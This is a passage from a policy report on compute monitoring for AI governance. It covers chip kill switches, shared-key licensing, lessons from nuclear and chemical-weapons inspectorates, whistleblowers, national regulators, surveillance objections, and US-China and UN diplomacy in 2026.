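| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | 7 | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | Off-switches, remote disabling |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | 3 | Joint cryptographic control of training runs |

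The numbers add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear in two tiers, usually because they have an easy version and a hard one. Remote disabling is in two tiers because it requires technical R&D but Ansari considers it politically speculative. The written descriptions put three more mechanisms in two tiers.

Ansari based the ratings on papers published from 2022 to 2026, rating the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and using the lower rating where sources disagreed. Nobody built or attacked any of the mechanisms for the study, and the review would miss secret government work. The exact counts therefore matter less than the pattern, which is that every control in the top tier works through a company or a customs office, while every control that stops the chip itself is still at the research stage or earlier.

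### What a halt needs besides hardware

Even with a perfect off-switch, most of the work of a halt would remain. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restrictions on training, inference and post-training (the further work that turns a trained model into a more capable product). If a dangerous model already exists, a ban on new training runs comes too late, and governments have to control who runs the model and for what. Governments must therefore decide beforehand which abilities would trigger a halt, and have people test models for them.

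Plans to limit or stop computation also have to keep models from spreading, because a stolen or published model can run on chips that no treaty covers. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examined therefore need strong protection against theft and limits on open release. Several, like the draft treaty, would also restrict research on better algorithms.

Whistleblower programmes, espionage and regular inspections of data centres are technically easier than changing the chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to any of them. They judge that protecting models against theft would take significant effort, and they rate on-chip mechanisms as the least ready because not even working prototypes exist. These ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. A government could still have trouble persuading a rival to allow a whistleblower programme, even though it requires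 no new technology.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Their proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine hardware limits, records of where chips go, and laws that authorise the restrictions, and they expect the system to fail if any of the three is missing. A chip that stops at a FLOP limit does little good if its owner can buy unregistered ones.

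In one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues describe, governments would stop the production of new AI chips, which requires no off-switch. Rivals could confirm the halt fairly easily because only a few dozen factories are advanced enough to make these chips. The halt might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, but it becomes less effective with each year that the existing stock of chips grows.

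### The dispute over kill switches

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a remote kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would learn to exploit. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, so an attacker might shut down much more than AI. The post compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with a backdoor for the US government. Security researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it became a lasting example of why users distrust such devices.

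Nvidia's post also responded to an accusation from China. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips gave outsiders hidden access. The United States had just allowed Nvidia to sell these chips in China again. *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* (Brodkin, 2025) dates the accusation, which Nvidia denied, to the week before the post. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, but the episode supports its claim that buyers may avoid such chips, since suspicion of a hidden function was enough to cause trouble in a large market.

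Part of Nvidia's argument applies only to secret functions. A FlexHEG device would have a public design, and its owner would know the rules before buying it. But openness does not remove the danger of a single point of failure, because anyone who stole the key for a remote halt could stop every chip that accepted it. An expiring licence is somewhat safer if the key is stolen, because the thief could use it only to keep chips running. To stop the chips, the thief would have to block renewals, and the owners would have until their licences expired to restore the service. The people who run the renewal service, and anyone who can pressure them, would still have a great deal of power.

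American legislators have mostly avoided the question. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a version of the Chip Security Act. One clause states that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a function that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, describes this as an explicit ban and adds that the location software could not slow a chip down or turn it off. The claim about the software is sound, but calling the clause a ban goes too far. The clause establishes only that the act does not require such a function, and a separate clause preserves the department's other powers.

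The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to another part of the bill, under which officials would study whether chips need further security mechanisms. The Center expects the study to include kill switches and ways to slow a chip's performance. The June 2026 amendment calls for a study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use", so buyers have some reason to fear that location checks are a first step.

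### One key or several

The most serious political objection is that one government could cut off everyone else's computing. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips, so an American agency would probably hold the keys unless an agreement gave them to someone else. A country whose hospitals and businesses ran on such chips would have to consider that risk before entering any dispute with the United States. Even FlexHEG's designers doubt that countries would accept fully automatic enforcement, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

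The usual proposal for preventing abuse is to require several governments' consent. Its effect depends on whether the chips need permission to run or an order to stop. If the United States and China must both sign every licence renewal, either can stop all the chips, including the other's, by declining to sign. If the chips instead run until both governments order a halt, neither government can cut off the other, but a violator can keep its own chips running by refusing to sign. A rule about signatures alone therefore cannot protect two rivals against both abuse and cheating. Plan A chooses the first arrangement and accepts that either side can halt the other's chips.

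With more parties, renewing a licence could require any three of five governments to agree. No single government could then switch off the others' chips or keep a violator's chips running. Each country would still have to trust that no three of the others would combine against it. Different decisions could also require different majorities, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for changes to the rules. Loosening a limit, for example, might take more signatures than renewing a licence.

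Nobody has built such a system, and an agreement would first have to settle what happens if a government doesn't reply in time. The system could treat silence as a refusal and stop the chips, or as consent and keep them running. A war or cyberattack could make a government unreachable when its reply mattered most. The parties would also need a way to replace a stolen key without letting one of them take over the system.

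### Chips already sold

A requirement for new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power. If that power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, chips made before the requirement began would provide about 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 2% after four. They would keep a larger share for longer if growth slowed. Their combined computing power would not shrink until they wore out, however. Today's stock is around 50 million H100-equivalents, and 20,000 of them can pass the EU's training threshold in about two weeks. Old chips would therefore gradually become unimportant under a rule that only slows the frontier, but would remain dangerous for as long as they work under a treaty with a fixed training ceiling.

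Retrofitting all the existing chips would mean opening about three million servers, if the average chip is equivalent to two H100s and each server holds eight chips. A firmware update would avoid this, but the owner has to install it. Some chips block a return to older firmware after an update, but that does not make the owner install the update. Nvidia also cannot sign firmware for Huawei's chips, so China would have to add an equivalent function to them and convince the United States that it worked.

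The designs leave open who would pay for this and what would happen to an owner who bought the chips legally but refused to comply. The Chip Security Act would not provide a legal basis for it, because the June amendment exempts chips inside the United States and rules out mandatory hardware changes for location checks.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Chips that lack a halting function would be kept in a few declared buildings with cameras, foreign inspectors and a power switch that both sides can reach. The host government could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips running, but the other side would know immediately.

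## What other inspection systems show about running CMC

Inspectors have worked at other countries' most sensitive sites. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left its gates. Both international plans would have inspectors do roughly the same at chip factories. Nuclear, chemical and missile agreements give some idea of the law, money, people and time such inspections require.

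### Three inspectorates

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons inspection | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The United States and Russia, each inspecting the other |
| Legal authority | Agreements with individual states, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined | Treaty between two states |
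| Staff | About 280 inspectors in 2021 | About 500 people in all | Government teams of up to ten |
| Budget | Roughly €150 million a year | Roughly €80 million a year | Part of national defence spending |
| Access | Declared nuclear sites, and more in states that accept a further protocol | Declared plants, plus short-notice "challenge" inspections elsewhere | 18 visits a year by each side |
| Preparation | About 15 years from the agency's founding to its standard agreement | About 12 years of negotiation, then four before inspections began | Ten months from signature to entry into force, after two decades of earlier inspections |

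In 1991 the IAEA discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency responded six years later with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it. Inspectors working from a register of declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way unless they could also visit undeclared sites.

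Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state, and the OPCW's council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority. The draft AI treaty instead requires consensus before a surprise inspection can begin. The chemical rule is clearly better for catching cheats, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing, so an AI agreement would probably need to make such inspections routine enough that requesting one does not imply an accusation.

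New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had more modest aims. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests its inspections as a model for data centres because the visits were few, highly structured and mostly about counting specific hardware. The treaty also shows how easily inspections can end. Visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

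Governments can prepare for inspections before a treaty is in force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation has drawn up procedures for inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. A similar body for AI could train inspectors and test equipment while governments negotiate.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that one data centre with 200,000 chips costs $9.3 billion, and the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget is about 2% of that. Finding enough inspectors may be harder. Shavit's chip-sampling plan would need 3,800 inspectors to enforce the draft treaty's ceiling, more than 13 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

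### How AI chips differ

Heavy commercial use does not by itself rule out inspection. The OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites a year, most of them ordinary chemical plants. But a chemical plant's equipment and materials reveal a good deal about what it makes, whereas the same AI chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

AI hardware also changes faster than weapons do. The American Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 and is still in use, while about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. Today's stock of around 50 million H100-equivalents could fill up to 500 sites of 100,000 each. If inspectors made 18 visits a year, choosing at random among 500 sites, each site would have less than a 4% chance of a visit that year. An agreement on AI would therefore need permanent inspectors or monitoring devices at the largest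 sites.

CMC differs most from other inspection systems in what inspectors would need to see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but in a data centre the computers hold the evidence. The IAEA can put numbered seals on containers of nuclear material and check later whether anyone has opened them. Seals on server racks could reveal tampering, but not what the chips had computed.

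*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies this conflict between transparency and security as the main political difficulty for some AI agreements. A military that depends on AI may not want a rival to know even where its chips are.

The history of arms control gives another reason for caution. Harack and colleagues describe a pessimistic reading of it and a more balanced one. On the pessimistic reading, governments have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. The United States, for example, gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones. A government that regards AI as the decisive technology may see no substitute for it. On the more balanced reading, dramatic new technologies have sometimes made governments consider controls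 they had previously thought impossible.

### What people can find out

Baker and colleagues list six ways to verify an AI agreement, each of which could in principle provide evidence on its own. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three well before the equipment for checking computations is ready.

Inspectors would check chips and records on site. They could visit on a schedule, stay permanently or arrive at short notice. An owner might hide hardware or alter the logs, so Wasil and colleagues propose combining inspections with other methods that have different weaknesses.

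Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between what employees say and what their employer has declared. They also give employees a regular chance to speak to an outsider, which matters if an employer or government blocks other forms of contact. But a state could coach its staff, and nobody knows how often interviewers would detect a prepared story. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

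Whistleblowers can report things that an inspector would not know to ask about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customer funds a day. The company settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. A similar programme could work well for a domestic limit on AI research. A whistleblower in an authoritarian state would need more than money, since the government might punish their relatives or stop them from leaving.

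The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87% if 200 people know (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 18% if 20 do. In practice a government would select loyal staff, so the chances would be lower. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

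National intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check the information states provide and to plan its visits. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest also using heat images, electricity use, customs records and reports of suspicious payments. A state could release a hidden data centre's heat into a large body of water, or place the site inside a power plant to mask its electricity use. An agency that finds something may be unwilling to reveal how, which makes it hard to convince other governments.

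Harack and colleagues see staff and inspectors as a useful second system that governments could set up fairly quickly. They would not rely on them alone to sustain an agreement, because people can be unreliable and may leak secrets. An early agreement might have to depend more heavily on staff and inspectors until better equipment was ready.

### What rivals could accept, and how soon

The Oxford report compares how well states could verify different kinds of agreement, as the following examples show.

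| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

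The row on data centres is the most relevant to CMC. Harack and colleagues think states could reach this stage within a few years. They estimate that simple monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, far less time than adding a new function inside the chips. In either case, serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full verification.

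This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that algorithms improve quickly, that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that the agreement has to cover even secret military uses of AI. But the estimate also assumes that governments make a serious effort. Lucid Computing expects to need 18 months to build and test a system for two servers, so the longer end of the range seems more likely.

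Harack and colleagues propose making checks acceptable to rivals through a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. It would do the same job as the sealed room in Cankaya's design. For military chips, they suggest monitored containers that a government could move to undisclosed places. The rival would know what rules the chips were following but not where they were. Governments can make later inspections easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment now.

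Rivals could also bargain over how certain a check must be, how long after the event it happens, and whether a person or only software examines the evidence. Harack and colleagues see the number of choices as a reason for optimism, since a government can concede one point to gain another. But a reluctant government can also argue over each choice, so negotiators would benefit from a simple first agreement covering only the largest sites.

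### What a national regulator would need

Foreign inspectors would usually work alongside a national authority, and a purely domestic rule would depend entirely on that authority. The authority would need the power to demand records from chip owners and cloud companies, enter data centres, and impose penalties large enough to deter violations. It would also need staff who understand the technology well enough to recognise a false answer.

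In the United States, different agencies hold different parts of what running CMC would require. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the officials who best understand advanced models have little power over them and those with power lack the technical knowledge.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it test their models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release. It is also exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

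An executive order from June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and encourages developers to provide access up to 30 days before release. That process is also voluntary, and it covers models rather than chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which already polices chip exports, is the most suitable agency for chips. The Department of Energy could contribute staff with security clearances, because its nuclear agency has tested Anthropic's models in secret facilities since April 2024. The National Security Agency also has relevant expertise, but companies and foreign governments would have reason to distrust an inspector that also spies.

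Combining these agencies would still leave legal gaps. American courts allow inspections without a normal search warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining. Data centres are not among them, so Congress would probably have to provide for special warrants or make consent to inspection a condition of a licence.

Penalties would need new rules as well. Civil fines for breaking export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, which is a serious threat to someone selling $2.5 billion worth of servers. But a company that runs a forbidden training job on its own chips makes no sale to base such a fine on, so fines based on total revenue would work better. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also lets the European Commission demand documents and access to models.

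The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a useful American model for site access. It licenses nuclear power plants, keeps its own inspectors at each one and recovers most of its costs through fees. The domestic pacing plan would similarly put auditors inside AI companies. In Britain, a cyber-security bill that the government intends to pass would regulate data centres, require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines. The bill doesn't cover what customers compute, but it would give a regulator a relationship with the sites that CMC would have to cover.

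### The surveillance objection

Many critics of Plan A called its chip rules draconian, an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the rules resemble American regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies also record each sale in a state database. Alexander, who is a doctor, finds the system extremely annoying and blames it for missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who neither make nor use these medicines hardly notice the rules.

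Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulation is. A chip expert he consulted thought it would start at the 20th percentile and also end at the 95th. Alexander also saw no complaints about dystopia when the United States attached conditions to chip sales to China in January 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those conditions apply to particular exports and not to every large domestic owner of chips.

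The comparison is fair when it comes to monitoring individuals, and may even understate Alexander's case. A prescription database lists patients and the medicines they take, while a chip register would mostly list companies. Chip factories are also fewer and larger than drug factories, so inspectors would have less need to search small premises.

The comparison is less reassuring about enforcement. From 2006 to 2012, registered American companies supplied pharmacies with about 76 billion opioid painkiller pills. The Drug Enforcement Administration had a database of the shipments, but many pills still reached the illegal market. A register of chips could fail in the same way if nobody acted on its data. Alexander distinguishes the direct effects of regulation from what governments do to enforce it, citing the ban on cocaine, which led to violent raids and powerful drug cartels. People already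 smuggle AI chips, and a much stricter limit would raise the rewards for smuggling, so enforcement could become harsher than it is for Xanax.

Checking what chips compute could also affect ordinary users. Alexander says Plan A would improve privacy because consumer AI services would keep no user data. But Cankaya's replay method depends on stored traffic, so Plan A would need an exemption for that traffic or a different method.

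The comparison with medicines does little to answer the objection about power. A regulator that limits the supply of Adderall cannot use that to control the rest of the economy. If advanced AI becomes as important as Plan A expects, an agency that decides who may have compute could favour its political allies or protect established companies from new competitors. Under Plan A, a foreign government could also eventually halt American chips, whereas no foreign government can close an American pharmacy.

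Alexander answers that power would also become concentrated without controls. He expects an AI race to usually end with one dominant company, which its government would then absorb or fight. This is a good reply to the assumption that an unregulated race would keep power dispersed. But the reply holds only if governments also adopt the parts of Plan A meant to spread power, and Alexander has doubts about that.

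### Safeguards against abuse

Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and centralise power. The simplest protection they propose is a narrow scope that leaves out small-scale computing. A law could also bar officials from using the register for unrelated purposes, such as taxation or immigration enforcement.

Shared control could prevent abuse within one country as well as between rival states. A regulator could be required to get a court's permission before halting a company's computing for more than a few days, and a separate body could review how the regulator used its powers. Waiting for a court would be acceptable for most violations, but in an emergency the regulator would need to act faster and have its actions reviewed afterwards.

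Governments could also give the powers an expiry date, so that the legislature has to vote to keep them, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. In 2008, Congress passed Section 702, a US surveillance law, with an expiry date. It renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the last renewal widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. An expiry date would work better if the powers lapsed unless an independent review found them still necessary.

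A fixed end date in a treaty between rival states has a different drawback, because each side can prepare to race as the date approaches. Expiry dates therefore work better for a government's domestic powers than for treaty limits.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss AI risks, but not joint limits on compute. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements about risks, benefits and incidents, but none that mention chips or compute.

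In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has publicly explained who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

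When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Harack and colleagues see the least prospect of verification in military AI.

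Compute is an issue between the United States and China because the United States restricts China's access to it. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent defends limits on the chips that China can buy or rent. An agreement on CMC would have to turn these one-sided controls into limits that both countries accept.

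The dialogue could also fade away. An earlier round of talks in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the American president changed, mainly because, according to Asia Society, the talks relied on diplomats without technical expertise or authority over advanced models. Asia Society expects the new talks to take at least one to two years and to produce technical exchanges and small confidence-building measures before anything like an arms-control treaty.

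Britain hopes to reach a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it leads the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. None of the aims mentions compute, but the independent experts could ask for compute records if the final agreement gave them that power.

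Britain intends to seek this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore have no domestic compute monitoring system to offer as a model. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China, which looks difficult after Trump's remarks in Shenzhen.

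UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for the broadest agreement. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, technologies that earned trust because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no proposal from him to count or limit chips, although the UN's scientific advisers had examined such methods in 2025.

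Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres made his first call discussed compute as something that poorer countries lack. They proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools could also make monitoring easier, because inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and users would have a reason to accept the rules. Plan A would offer other countries a similar exchange.
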